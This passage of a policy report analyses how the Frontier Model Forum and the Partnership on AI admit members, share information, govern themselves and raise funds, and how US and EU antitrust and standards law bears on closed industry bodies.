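The Forum also limits what a recipient may do with the information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, safety evaluations and plans for responding to incidents. A company may use what it learns to close a safety gap in a model, but not simply to make the model more capable. The Forum does not describe how it checks compliance, and an engineer who has read a rival's account of a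 dangerous capability could find it commercially useful.

The evidence that the exchange works comes from the Forum itself. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports exchanges of the kinds the agreement covers. Its examples (vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols) do not include a warning about a dangerous capability, which is probably the most commercially sensitive thing a developer could share. The update also does not say how many exchanges took place or whether all six companies contributed, so although the sharing quite plausibly helped, an outsider cannot tell by how much.

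In the same update, the Forum said its planned pilot with non-members would start with other frontier AI companies. The founders' 2023 mandate was to set up secure channels among companies, governments and other stakeholders. By May 2026, the Forum had built a channel among its own members, was still working on expanding it to non-members, and was exploring an exchange with governments.

The Forum's main argument for starting small is that sharing information requires trust. A company that reveals a weakness may help its competitors, attract a regulator's attention or expose itself to a lawsuit, and it will stop sharing if it thinks any of these is likely. A small membership also lets the Forum connect the teams working on a particular problem without overloading them with reports they cannot use.

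A secret is more likely to leak when more members receive it. Suppose each company receiving a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. In a body of six, a member tells five others, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. In a body of a hundred, a member tells 99 others, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, but any similar figure would be a reason to limit how many companies receive the secret.

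The risk of a leak is not much of a reason to stop at six members. A seventh company, if it were as careful as the others, would raise the chance of a leak from 4.9 to 5.9 per cent, and every warning would help protect its users. Suppose a member finds a jailbreak that also works on Mistral's models. The other five members can fix their own models, but Mistral has no right to hear about it. If nobody warns Mistral, an attacker who fails with Claude or ChatGPT can use Mistral's models instead. Open-weight developers lose the most, because they need the warning before release, while they can still fix the model.

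The members could warn more companies, without publishing anything, by admitting a few more recipients to the exchange but not giving them board seats. The planned pilot would do roughly this, so the Forum has accepted that a company can be trusted with confidential information without being a member.

### Distillation as a security problem and a business problem

Adversarial distillation is the hard case for this arrangement, because preventing it would protect both the public and the members' sales. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, warned that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, and that state-linked groups could then turn the results against the United States. He also warned that once somebody releases a distilled model openly, criminals can use its capabilities without safeguards.

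Meserole overstated his case when he said that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against distillation. A water company that patches its software is safer whichever model an attacker uses, and Meserole himself recommended using AI for this sort of defence. His point about lost safeguards is still valid without that claim.

The commercial interest is equally clear. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says that distillation lets foreign laboratories build advanced models at a fraction of the cost. Those laboratories can then undercut the companies they copied, or give their models away.

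Suppose a French start-up distilled a member's model in breach of its terms, tested the result thoroughly and added strong safeguards. Most of the security objection would disappear, but the member would lose just as many customers. If the Forum's members pursued that start-up as hard as they pursue Chinese laboratories, their motive would more likely be business than security.

The Forum issued a brief on distillation on February 23, 2026, the same day that Anthropic published its own account of distillation attacks. On April 6, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

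Meserole gave Congress a more cautious account on June 4. In spoken remarks that Just Security quotes, he said antitrust law had forced members into "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

Both accounts can be true. Bloomberg described efforts to detect distillation, and Meserole said that members had talked warily about detection but had not discussed a joint response. Bloomberg also named only three of the six members, so the cooperation may not have involved the whole Forum. The accounts still differ in tone, and each has a weakness. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, while Meserole was asking for clearer antitrust guidance and so had reason to stress how much the law held his members back.

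The competition problem also becomes serious when companies move from sharing what they detect to coordinating how they respond. If Google tells OpenAI that an account looks suspicious, OpenAI can investigate and make its own decision. But if the two agree to cut off the same customer or hold back their models together, rivals are jointly deciding whom to serve and when to sell. Even if their motives are excellent, customers would have fewer alternatives.

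Developers outside the Forum also had a stake in this. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a public advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI released in September, lists Grok among the targets, along with Claude, GPT and Gemini. Grok's developer belongs to SpaceX, which is not a member. On the available evidence, SpaceX faced the same campaigns but was not part of the channel that three of its competitors were using to detect them. The advisory was available to SpaceX, but it came out five months after Bloomberg's report. SpaceX may have had its own contacts with those companies or with the government.

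### The bill of July 2026

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, two from each party, introduced a bill to remove the antitrust obstacle. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, or that agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce those risks. Companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing before a joint delay.

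The protection would cover any two or more "non-Federal entities", whether or not they belong to the Forum or any other body. An article in Just Security, written by supporters of the bill who had advised its sponsors, stresses that smaller developers could use the protection too. The sponsors name the Forum as one of several bodies through which companies might cooperate. The Act would therefore weaken one legal argument for keeping the group small, but it would not oblige a member to warn anyone outside it.

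The bill lists six kinds of risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. Distillation counts when China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or an entity controlled by one of their governments does it in a way that significantly threatens national security. The bill would probably not cover the careful French start-up unless its copying created a substantial risk of one of the other harms.

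The sponsors tried to address mixed motives with an "exclusive purpose" test. A company would have to act to reduce a listed risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other purpose. If sued, the company would have to prove this and its good faith. The test is hard to apply to distillation, because the companies would argue that protecting their revenue is a side effect of protecting the country, and a court would have to decide whether a benefit worth so much money was really incidental.

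A company that received information would also need internal controls to stop its staff from using it for other purposes. The government could ask a court to block cooperation that was likely to increase the overall risk, even if the companies had acted in good faith. The bill states that its protection for information-sharing does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. This restriction does not cover the separate protection for joint delays, where the main additional check is advance notice to the Justice Department.

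The public would not see those notices, because the bill exempts them from disclosure. One argument for the exemption is that a notice might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Meserole had asked in June for clarity about when the government might publish sensitive information that companies share voluntarily. But the antitrust division would be the only outsider sure to be told that several developers had agreed to hold back a product. Customers and competitors might never learn of the agreement or the reasons for it.

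Google is the only Forum member on the sponsors' list of supporters, which also includes the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The Forum is not on the list, as expected given its policy against lobbying.

The bill has made little visible progress. In late August, FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), showed that the House version had not moved beyond the Judiciary Committee. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, but there is no sign that it became law. By mid-September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for acting before the midterm elections as "essentially shut".

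Lawmakers have since proposed an approach that would rely less on private channels. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on countering distillation. If the guidance were public, companies could read it without holding a board seat. The sponsors of the July bill will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

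## How the Partnership on AI admits members, shares out seats and raises money

The virologist whose university cannot join the Forum could ask the university to apply to the Partnership instead. The Partnership's published rules do not test applicants' technical capability, and its partners include the MIT Media Lab and an image-processing laboratory at the University of Waterloo. But the university would be one of about 140 partners, most of which have no director on the board.

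### Joining

According to its governance page, companies and other organisations can apply to join the Partnership on AI at any time of year, and the board must approve every application. Companies that join make an annual charitable contribution. The page lists no such requirement for non-profits.

The Partnership takes applications all year, so existing partners can't shut others out by not holding an admissions round. Board approval presumably protects it from applicants that only want to use its name, but the page gives no reason for the rule and lists no criteria for accepting or refusing applicants. The Forum is more open in this respect, because a developer it rejected could compare its own record with published criteria. Companies hold half the seats on the Partnership's board, so if admission takes a majority, a campaign group that had attacked several of them would need at least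 one company's vote.

The Partnership charges only companies, so a small charity can take part without paying. Companies that pay, however, may expect something in return. The Partnership therefore treats its primary corporate funding as general operating support, which donors cannot tie to a particular programme or exchange for goods and services. Amazon, for example, could not earmark its annual contribution for a study of warehouse work and then expect a say in the conclusions. The Partnership may accept other corporate money on different terms, since the page applies this rule only to "primary" corporate funding, but it gives no examples.

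The number of partners has grown steadily. In May 2017 the Partnership added 22 organisations at once, 14 of them non-profits, according to Associations Now's *Partnership AI welcomes new members including 14 nonprofits* (2017). The Partnership's undated page *How We Work* mentions "nearly 100" partners, and its *Annual report 24* (2025) gives 128 in 16 countries. The 2025 list has 141 names, which matches those 128 plus the 13 new partners announced in the Partnership's *Annual Report 2025*. Google, Google.org and DeepMind each count separately.

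Roughly two dozen of the Partnership's 141 members are companies, including every Forum member except Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a director of the Partnership in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, according to tax records collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

Some members have left even as the total has risen. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch joined in May 2017, but neither is on the 2025 list. eBay and Salesforce are no longer on it either. An organization missing from the list has not always cut ties, since a Salesforce executive still praises the company's work on the Partnership's committee on business uses of AI.

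### The board

The bylaws require the equal representation that the founders promised, so that companies cannot outvote everyone else. Google and DeepMind share one seat and alternate in it each year, which keeps their corporate group from having two votes.

For the first few years, the founders held the company seats on the board. Partnership on AI then opened these seats to other companies and planned to expand the board to 18 directors within three years, according to its announcement *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. The announcement is undated, but it covers the previous five years and lists Rebecca Finlay as chief executive, so it probably dates from late 2021 or 2022. Tax records list 11 directors in both 2021 and 2022, 15 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

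The announcement guaranteed only a "multistakeholder balance", but the governance page still specifies equal numbers. The return for 2024 does not give the directors' employers, but judging by where they worked, the 18 directors appear to split nine and nine, with the BBC counted as a public body. The totals for earlier years are odd numbers, so one side may have been a director short at times, unless the records include people who left during the year.

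Partnership on AI completed the expansion in 2024 with directors from Microsoft, the bank Capital One, the ACLU, the Ford Foundation, Brown University and the University of Pretoria. The chair also no longer comes from a large technology company. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was the founding chair, and Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded him. Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, was appointed chair in 2026. The vice-chairs are Prem Natarajan of Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, who founded the AI Equity Lab. None of the three represents a member of the Forum.

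Forum members still have seats on the Partnership's board. Helen King of Google DeepMind joined in 2025, and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, joined in 2024. Crampton appears to have sat on the Forum's board too, since Microsoft's director there has the same job title. The Forum's other directors would also all have come from AI developers, while half of the Partnership's board came from outside business.

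Partners do not get a seat by joining, and the governance page mentions no election in which they choose directors. A nominations committee led by Carol Rose of the ACLU of Massachusetts ran the expansion. If every director came from a partner organisation, two dozen companies would share nine seats and nearly 120 other organisations would share the other nine, so a company would be about five times as likely as a non-profit to have a director. Some non-profit directors come from outside the partnership (the University of Pretoria, for example, is not on the partner list), which slightly lowers non-profit partners' chances.

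This may be fair, because companies make most of the decisions that the Partnership wants to influence, and they might ignore a board on which they had three seats out of 18. But dividing seats equally between the two sectors, rather than among all partners, favours the sector with fewer partners.

### Who decides what the guidance says

Directors oversee the organisation and approve its overall strategy, but they do not decide what an individual project finds or recommends. The Partnership on AI says this applies even when the recommendations go against the founding companies' commercial interests.

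The rule restricts the non-profit directors as much as the company directors. The ACLU's director cannot add a paragraph on the surveillance of warehouse workers any more than Amazon's director can delete one. Equal seats give the non-profits half the votes on strategy and admissions, but no vote as directors on the text of a guideline.

Staff run the projects with advice from steering committees, small groups of partners and outside experts that the Partnership invites and that meet regularly. The Partnership also holds workshops and quarterly meetings for partners. Neither *How We Work* nor the governance page requires a steering committee to have as many members from non-profits as from companies, or explains who approves a final text. Staff may well take great care over the balance, but the bylaws' promise of equality applies to the board, and most arguments over wording presumably happen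 outside it.

### Money

The Partnership's 2024 revenue was $9.0 million, about three times the Forum's latest annual figure. The table lists amounts in millions of dollars, from tax records that ProPublica collected.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
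| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The founding companies gave multi-year grants, which probably explains why the Partnership raised so much more than it spent in its first two years. It then ran a deficit for five years in a row and used up about $7.3 million, more than half of its net assets. Its staff fell from 38 in 2020 to 28 in 2024, when it returned to a surplus. The Partnership therefore has reason to worry about losing a large donor.

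The Partnership on AI's tax returns do not separate corporate from philanthropic money, but its annual report for 2025 puts the split at 53 per cent corporate and 47 per cent philanthropic. If revenue was close to the 2024 level, companies gave about $4.8 million. Foundations could not easily replace that money.

An older tax return shows more clearly how few donors provide most of the money. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), which covers 2020, lists 14 large contributions without naming the donors. They total $7.05 million, about 97 per cent of all contributions that year. The largest was $1.1 million. Seven donors gave exactly $400,000 each, which looks like a standard rate for big corporate partners, though some of the seven could be foundations.

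Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, shows that large donors remained important over the five years from 2020 to 2024. To qualify as publicly supported under the main tax test, a charity must get at least a third of its support from the public. Gifts from one private donor generally count towards this only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total support over five years. The Partnership's total support over that period was $35.0 million, so the limit was about $700,000 per donor. The amounts donors gave above the limit came to $15.0 million, or 45 per cent of all contributions. These donors' full share was higher, because that figure excludes the first $700,000 from each. The Partnership passed the test with 52 per cent public support.

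Foundations also have their own interests. Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation took a non-profit seat in 2024, and Ford is a founding partner of Humanity AI, a philanthropic programme that gave Partnership on AI $500,000 in May 2026. Ford does not sell AI systems, so its interests differ from Microsoft's. But a small charity that disagrees with both a company and a foundation may find that both are funders.

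### From draft to adoption: the synthetic media framework

One of the Partnership's best-known outputs is its framework for synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video made or altered with AI. The Partnership published it in February 2023 after consulting dozens of organisations. It contains recommendations for those who build the tools, create content with them or distribute the results. A central recommendation is to disclose that content is synthetic, with a visible label or a hidden signal such as a watermark.

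OpenAI, Adobe, TikTok, the BBC and WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, were among the first supporters. Google joined later. The 2025 annual report does not record what companies objected to during the drafting or what staff changed as a result, so a reader who finds a recommendation weak cannot tell whether a company asked for that, a non-profit thought it sensible or nobody proposed anything stronger.

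Besides signing the framework, 18 supporters gave Partnership on AI case studies on how they had applied it, and Partnership on AI published an analysis of the lessons. The last round of case studies came from Google and two civil-society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa. The case studies give outsiders something specific to question and let them compare a company's account with those of groups that deal with the effects of false images.

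The case studies are still supporters' accounts of their own work. A company that labels every image from its popular app, but none of those that other businesses make through its paid service, could submit an honest case study that covers only the app. The annual report mentions no independent inspection and no penalty for a supporter that ignores the framework.

The Partnership's pilot projects work similarly. According to *How We Work*, participants assess their own practices, decide which systems to improve and report the results. This probably makes companies easier to recruit, since they can start with a system they are willing to discuss. It also means the systems that most need attention may never enter a pilot.

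The Partnership came closer to checking on model providers in a later report about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. It examined how providers were documenting the effects of their models after release and where they were having difficulty. NIST cited the work in its own report, which suggests that the Partnership's findings can reach government but does not show that any provider improved its documentation.

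### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital-rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, saying publicly that civil society had a shrinking role in the organisation. It had joined hoping to influence corporate behaviour, but had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and the Partnership had not endorsed one.

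The Partnership could change civil society's role by rewriting its own rules, but it had much less power over how companies behaved after a meeting. Even a board made up entirely of campaigners could not have ordered Amazon or Microsoft to consult Access Now before selling a product.

The call for a ban was harder still to accommodate. The Partnership on AI's published criteria for new lines of work include whether partners are committed to the topic ("e.g. funding, engagement") and whether they might adopt the recommendations. These criteria are undated and may be later than the resignation, but a proposal to ban a technology that some partners sell would do badly on both, however strong the case for it. The criteria make sense for an organisation that hopes to change its partners' practice by agreement, but they also discourage recommendations that its corporate partners would be sure to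 reject.

Neither the governance page nor the announcement of the new bylaws mentions Access Now. The governance page does reply to such complaints in general terms, stating that partners contribute to the Partnership's decisions collectively but cannot dictate them individually. This does not answer the complaint that companies came to the meetings and then carried on as before, though it would be a fair reply to a group that resigned only because it lost an argument over facial recognition.

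Since then, the Partnership's board has grown and has more non-profit directors, the founding companies no longer hold all the corporate seats, and the chair comes from a public broadcaster. In 2025 the Partnership also set up the SAIGE Council, a standing group of researchers and other experts who advise it on the independence and rigour of its work. These reforms mainly change who takes part. The synthetic media case studies do more to address Access Now's complaint about corporate behaviour, because in them companies describe what they did.

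Access Now has not returned, according to the 2025 partner list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch are also missing from the list, which gives no reasons, and they may have left for different reasons than Access Now. Other rights groups have stayed, including the ACLU, Article 19 and WITNESS. They presumably still see some value in taking part, even if it is only the chance to hear companies' plans early and object in person.

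### Equal seats and equal influence

The non-profit directors hold nine of the 18 votes, so they could block a strategy that served only the companies if they voted together. They may often split, because the Ford Foundation, a university computer scientist and the BBC have different concerns, and the companies would need only one of the non-profit directors to form a majority. The companies' interests also differ, since Capital One buys AI systems that some of the other directors' employers sell.

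The power to block is less useful to groups that want change. If the board deadlocks, companies can carry on as they are, while the ACLU or a workers' group gets nothing. The non-profits therefore depend more on the Partnership producing something, so they have a reason to accept a weaker recommendation rather than none.

Most directors also spend little time on the Partnership: an average of one hour a week, according to its 2024 return, compared with 40 for senior staff. They can set a direction in that time, but they cannot follow every draft. Much of the day-to-day influence must therefore belong to the Partnership's employees, whose pay and benefits take up nearly 70 per cent of its spending. This is a point in the Partnership's favour, because a company that wants to weaken a guideline has to persuade people who work for a charity and cannot simply have its own staff write the text.

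Companies have an advantage in the discussions around a draft, though. A large developer can send a policy specialist to every workshop and have an engineer check the details, while a charity with ten employees may have to choose between the workshop and its other work. Both have the same right to attend, but the developer is likely to submit more comments and notice more of the changes between drafts.

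How much technical knowledge matters depends on the subject. A developer knows far more than outsiders about how its model behaves before release, and it can decide what to reveal. But on synthetic media, WITNESS may know more than OpenAI about how false videos affect people trying to document abuse. Developers' advantage in knowledge is probably greatest on frontier model safety, where outsiders often depend on them for access to the evidence.

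A partner's money matters most when the partner threatens to leave. In 2024 the Partnership spent about $208,000 per employee on pay and benefits, so losing a donor that gave $400,000 a year would remove the funding for roughly two jobs. The Partnership loses no compulsory contribution when a non-profit leaves. Its rules on unearmarked gifts prevent a company from buying a particular result, but a manager may still wonder whether a harsh report will put next year's contribution at risk. The accounts contain no evidence that this has changed a report, though such caution would rarely show up in them.

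Non-profits give the Partnership credibility that the companies need. Without them, it would be a group of businesses and their funders writing about their own conduct, and the public would give its advice less weight. If the ACLU, UNICEF and several universities resigned together, they could seriously damage the Partnership. A single resignation has much less effect, and the Partnership added partners after Access Now left.

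The equal split of board seats protects civil society from being outvoted on the Partnership's direction, but it does not give civil society equal influence over what the Partnership publishes or what companies do with it. Adding non-profit directors would do little to close that gap. Paying small organisations for their time in working groups would probably help more, as would publishing each partner's comments on a draft beside the final text.

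## What antitrust and standards law says about closed membership

American law gives developers no general right to join the Forum and charities no right to vote on the Partnership's guidelines, but antitrust law restricts how competitors who run a joint body may treat a competitor they exclude. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Since every commercial agreement restrains trade a little, courts prohibit only the unreasonable ones. They hold some kinds, such as price-fixing, illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

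These rules matter more for the Forum than for the Partnership on AI, because competing companies control the Forum. They would help a rejected developer more than they would help METR, which does not compete with the Forum's members.

### When competitors may exclude a rival

The Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative, served more than 1,200 member newspapers in the 1940s, and its bylaws barred them from selling news to nonmembers. A newspaper that competed with no member could join for free if the board agreed. A newspaper that did compete with a member needed either that member's consent or a majority vote of the members. If it joined without that consent, it also had to pay 10 per cent of everything AP had collected from the applicant's competitors in the area since 1900. For a morning paper in New York, that payment came to $1.4 million.

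In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Associated Press's (AP's) membership bylaws restrained trade on their face. AP's side argued that its news was not indispensable, and some newspapers did manage without it. The Court rejected indispensability as the test because a newspaper without AP news was still likely to be at a disadvantage, which AP's members had agreed to maintain. The order the Court approved let AP continue to restrict admission, but members could no longer set conditions for their local competitors, and AP had to ignore an applicant's effect on competition when judging the application.

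Radiant Burners twice submitted its ceramic gas burner to the American Gas Association, which never gave it a seal of approval. The company's complaint alleged that competing manufacturers influenced the tests and that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The lower courts dismissed the case because the complaint did not show harm to the general public. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961), the Supreme Court revived the case, reasoning that nobody would buy a burner, however good, if they could not get gas for it. The Court ruled only on whether the complaint described a violation, not on whether its allegations were true.

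In 1985 the Supreme Court made exclusion cases harder to win without proof of harm, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*. Northwest, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers, had expelled Pacific without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific could still buy at the members' price, but it lost an annual rebate that had last been worth about $10,000. The Court held that courts should not automatically condemn such an expulsion unless the plaintiff shows that the cooperative has market power, or exclusive access to something rivals need to compete effectively. Pacific had shown neither. The Court added that antitrust law does not itself require a hearing, and that the fairness of the procedure does not determine whether an exclusion is legal.

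The Court asked whether Northwest controlled something essential only to decide whether the plaintiff could skip the detailed inquiry into competitive effects. A plaintiff who fails that test can still win by proving that the exclusion harmed competition. The decision is therefore compatible with the AP case, in which the Court refused to ask whether AP's news was indispensable. Judging by the AP case, a serious handicap may be harm enough.

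### Private rules and captured standards

Some joint bodies also make rules for their market. The Fashion Originators' Guild had 176 makers of women's clothes among its members. It wanted to stop other firms from selling cheap copies of its members' designs, which had no patent or copyright protection. It registered the designs, sent inspectors into shops and set up tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. Members refused to sell to retailers who stocked copies, and the Guild fined members who broke the boycott. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them because of threats.

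In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the Guild's boycott of retailers that sold copied designs. Justice Hugo Black called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for interstate commerce and punished those who broke them. The Guild had offered evidence that its methods were reasonable and protected workers and consumers, but the Court held that the Commission did not have to hear it. The Court added that even if copying were illegal in every state, competitors could not combine to suppress it.

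That ruling is a problem for companies trying to stop distillation, because if the Forum's members agreed to refuse the same suspected distillers, they would be doing something close to what the Guild did. They would have a stronger case than the Guild, since a distilled model, unlike a copied dress, could help someone attack a water company. But the ruling helps explain why the members have been cautious about a joint response and why the sponsors of the July 2026 bill proposed an exemption.

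The other two cases involve much broader organisations. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers had more than 90,000 members and published over 400 codes and standards. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, which made safety devices for boilers, asked the society to interpret its boiler code. Volunteers with ties to the company helped produce an answer that its salesmen could use to suggest that a device made by a rival, Hydrolevel, was unsafe. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the Court observed that the society's codes were only advisory but had a powerful influence. The Court held the society itself liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority.

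The National Fire Protection Association's members came from industry, labour, universities, insurers, medicine, fire services and government. In 1980 they were due to vote on a proposal that the association's electrical code allow plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, paid more than $100,000 in expenses, and directed them at the meeting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

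A jury found that Allied Tube, the largest steel producer involved, had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly on a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. It still awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court refused Allied Tube the immunity companies have when they lobby a government, because the steel makers had organised the deciding vote themselves rather than trying to persuade someone else to decide. The Court added that following an association's rules is no defence if those rules lack safeguards against biased members.

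A large and varied membership did not prevent abuse in either organisation. It even made the steel makers' plan possible, because they could buy memberships for enough voters. Opening the Forum to anyone who paid a fee could therefore make it easier to capture, unless the Forum also limited each interest's votes.

### Does the Forum control anything its rivals need?

If Mistral applied to the Forum, was refused and sued, it could easily show an agreement among competitors, provided the six directors had voted on its application. It would be harder to show that it needed the confidential channel. Mistral built a model that beat GPT-5.5 on most of Amazon's measures without belonging to the Forum, so membership does not look essential for competing.

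Mistral might do better by arguing that the Forum has market power. The Forum sells nothing, but a court could look at the combined position of its members, which include most of the leading American developers. The Forum would reply that it has to limit who receives its warnings, and in Northwest the Court accepted that a cooperative needs reasonable rules to function. That reply would be less convincing if the Forum had admitted a company with weaker security than Mistral's, because a court might suspect that the security concern was a pretext.

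Mistral would still have an argument under the AP decision. Hearing of a weakness weeks after its competitors would be a real handicap, though Mistral would need evidence of how often such delays occurred. AP's importance was easy to measure because papers with its service had 96 per cent of the country's morning circulation, but the Forum has not published how many warnings its members exchange.

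The exchange itself is probably lawful if members use it only to fix security problems. In 2014, according to Just Security, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. But in late 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies less sure what other collaboration was allowed. According to the same article, public safety arguments do not fare well under the rule of reason. The Forum would therefore be wise to defend refusing an applicant by showing that secrecy helps members make better products, rather than by claiming that the public is safer with fewer members.

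The Frontier Model Forum's published guidance poses little antitrust risk at present. Its briefs are free and optional, so having no vote on them does not make Mistral's models harder to sell.

### If buyers, insurers or regulators required conformity

Guidance can become harder to ignore when other organizations start to require it, even if its text stays the same. Many insurers would not cover buildings that fell short of the electrical code, and many inspectors and distributors would not use products that it left out. Similarly, a hospital's insurer could decide to cover only AI systems whose developers followed a Forum brief. If that brief required developers to be able to suspend a model after release, a developer of open-weight models could not comply, however carefully it had tested them. The hospital would then have to choose another supplier, quite possibly a Forum member.

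An insurer that adopted the brief on its own initiative would not be part of any conspiracy. The excluded developer would have to challenge how the Forum wrote the brief, as the plastic manufacturer challenged the vote on conduit. All the Forum's voting directors come from companies with a financial interest in the result, so the Forum could not point to disinterested voters as a safeguard.

A joint refusal to supply would be legally riskier for the members. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing power. If they agreed through the Forum to host only models that followed its guidance, the case would closely resemble Radiant Burners, with computing power in place of gas. The Court noted in Allied Tube that joint efforts to enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on what the standard should be.

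If a regulator wrote the brief into law, the excluded developer might lose more sales but have less chance of compensation. Companies that urge a government to restrict trade are immune from antitrust liability for any restriction it validly imposes. The plastic manufacturer's award covered the code's direct effect on the market but not the harm caused by governments adopting it. The same immunity probably covers the Forum's responses to government consultations, even though rival companies wrote them together.

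### The conditions for open standard-setting

Public bodies that rely on private standards also have reason to check how someone wrote them. In Circular A-119, OMB (2016), the White House budget office, sets policy on how federal agencies use such standards. The circular describes five features of a proper process:

- openness, so that interested parties can take part;
- balance, so that no single interest dominates;
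- due process, which Walls & Ceilings' *Alternatives to LEED* quotes as including notice of meetings, time to review drafts and access to other participants' objections;
- an appeals process;
- consensus, meaning general agreement after fair consideration of objections, though not necessarily unanimity.

ASTM International, which writes standards, says agencies should look for these features when they evaluate a standard. An agency has less reason to adopt a standard that lacks them, though such a standard is not illegal.

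The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies, gives traditional numerical limits for balance among interests (ANSI, 2021). No single interest makes up more than a third of the voting group for safety standards, or a majority for other standards.

The five features can also affect a lawsuit, because a 2004 federal law protects qualifying standards bodies from automatic condemnation while they develop standards, and a body must have all five to qualify. Competition Policy International (2019) describes a case against AMTSO, a body that wrote standards for testing security software. AMTSO's side claimed the law's protection, but the Justice Department urged the court not to dismiss the case yet, partly because of what the complaint alleged about AMTSO's membership. The Forum would probably face the same objection if somebody sued over one of its briefs and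 it claimed to be a standards body.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors set out a safe harbour for agreements on standards. Such an agreement will normally not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If an agreement falls outside the safe harbour, the Commission would examine its actual effects rather than treat it as automatically unlawful. The guidelines also allow a small group to start the work where necessary, provided others can join in at important stages.

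Neither the Forum nor the Partnership claims to be an accredited standards body, so neither breaks a rule by failing to meet these conditions. The scores below are based on what each has published about itself.

| Condition | The Forum | The Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (US) | No: only frontier developers can join | Partly: any organisation may apply, but the board approves applications without published criteria |
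| Balance (US) | No: every director comes from a developer | Partly: equal board seats, but no such rule for steering committees |
| Due process (US) | Not shown: outside experts attend meetings, but objections stay unpublished | Partly: partners and experts advise, with no published right to see objections |
| Appeals (US) | None published | None published |
| Consensus (US) | Partly: briefs report agreement among members | Not shown: no published rule on who approves a text |
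| Unrestricted participation (EU) | No | Partly |
| Transparent procedure (EU) | No | Partly: it explains how projects run, but not how it settles wording |
| No duty to comply (EU) | Yes | Yes |
| Fair access to the result (EU) | Yes: free online | Yes: free online |

The Partnership does better, but by less than its equal board seats might suggest. If all its corporate directors count as one interest, they hold exactly half the seats, which would pass ANSI's test for ordinary standards but fail its stricter test for safety standards. Counting banks that buy AI separately from companies that sell it would be reasonable and would improve the result. The bigger problem is that the Partnership keeps directors out of the substance of projects.

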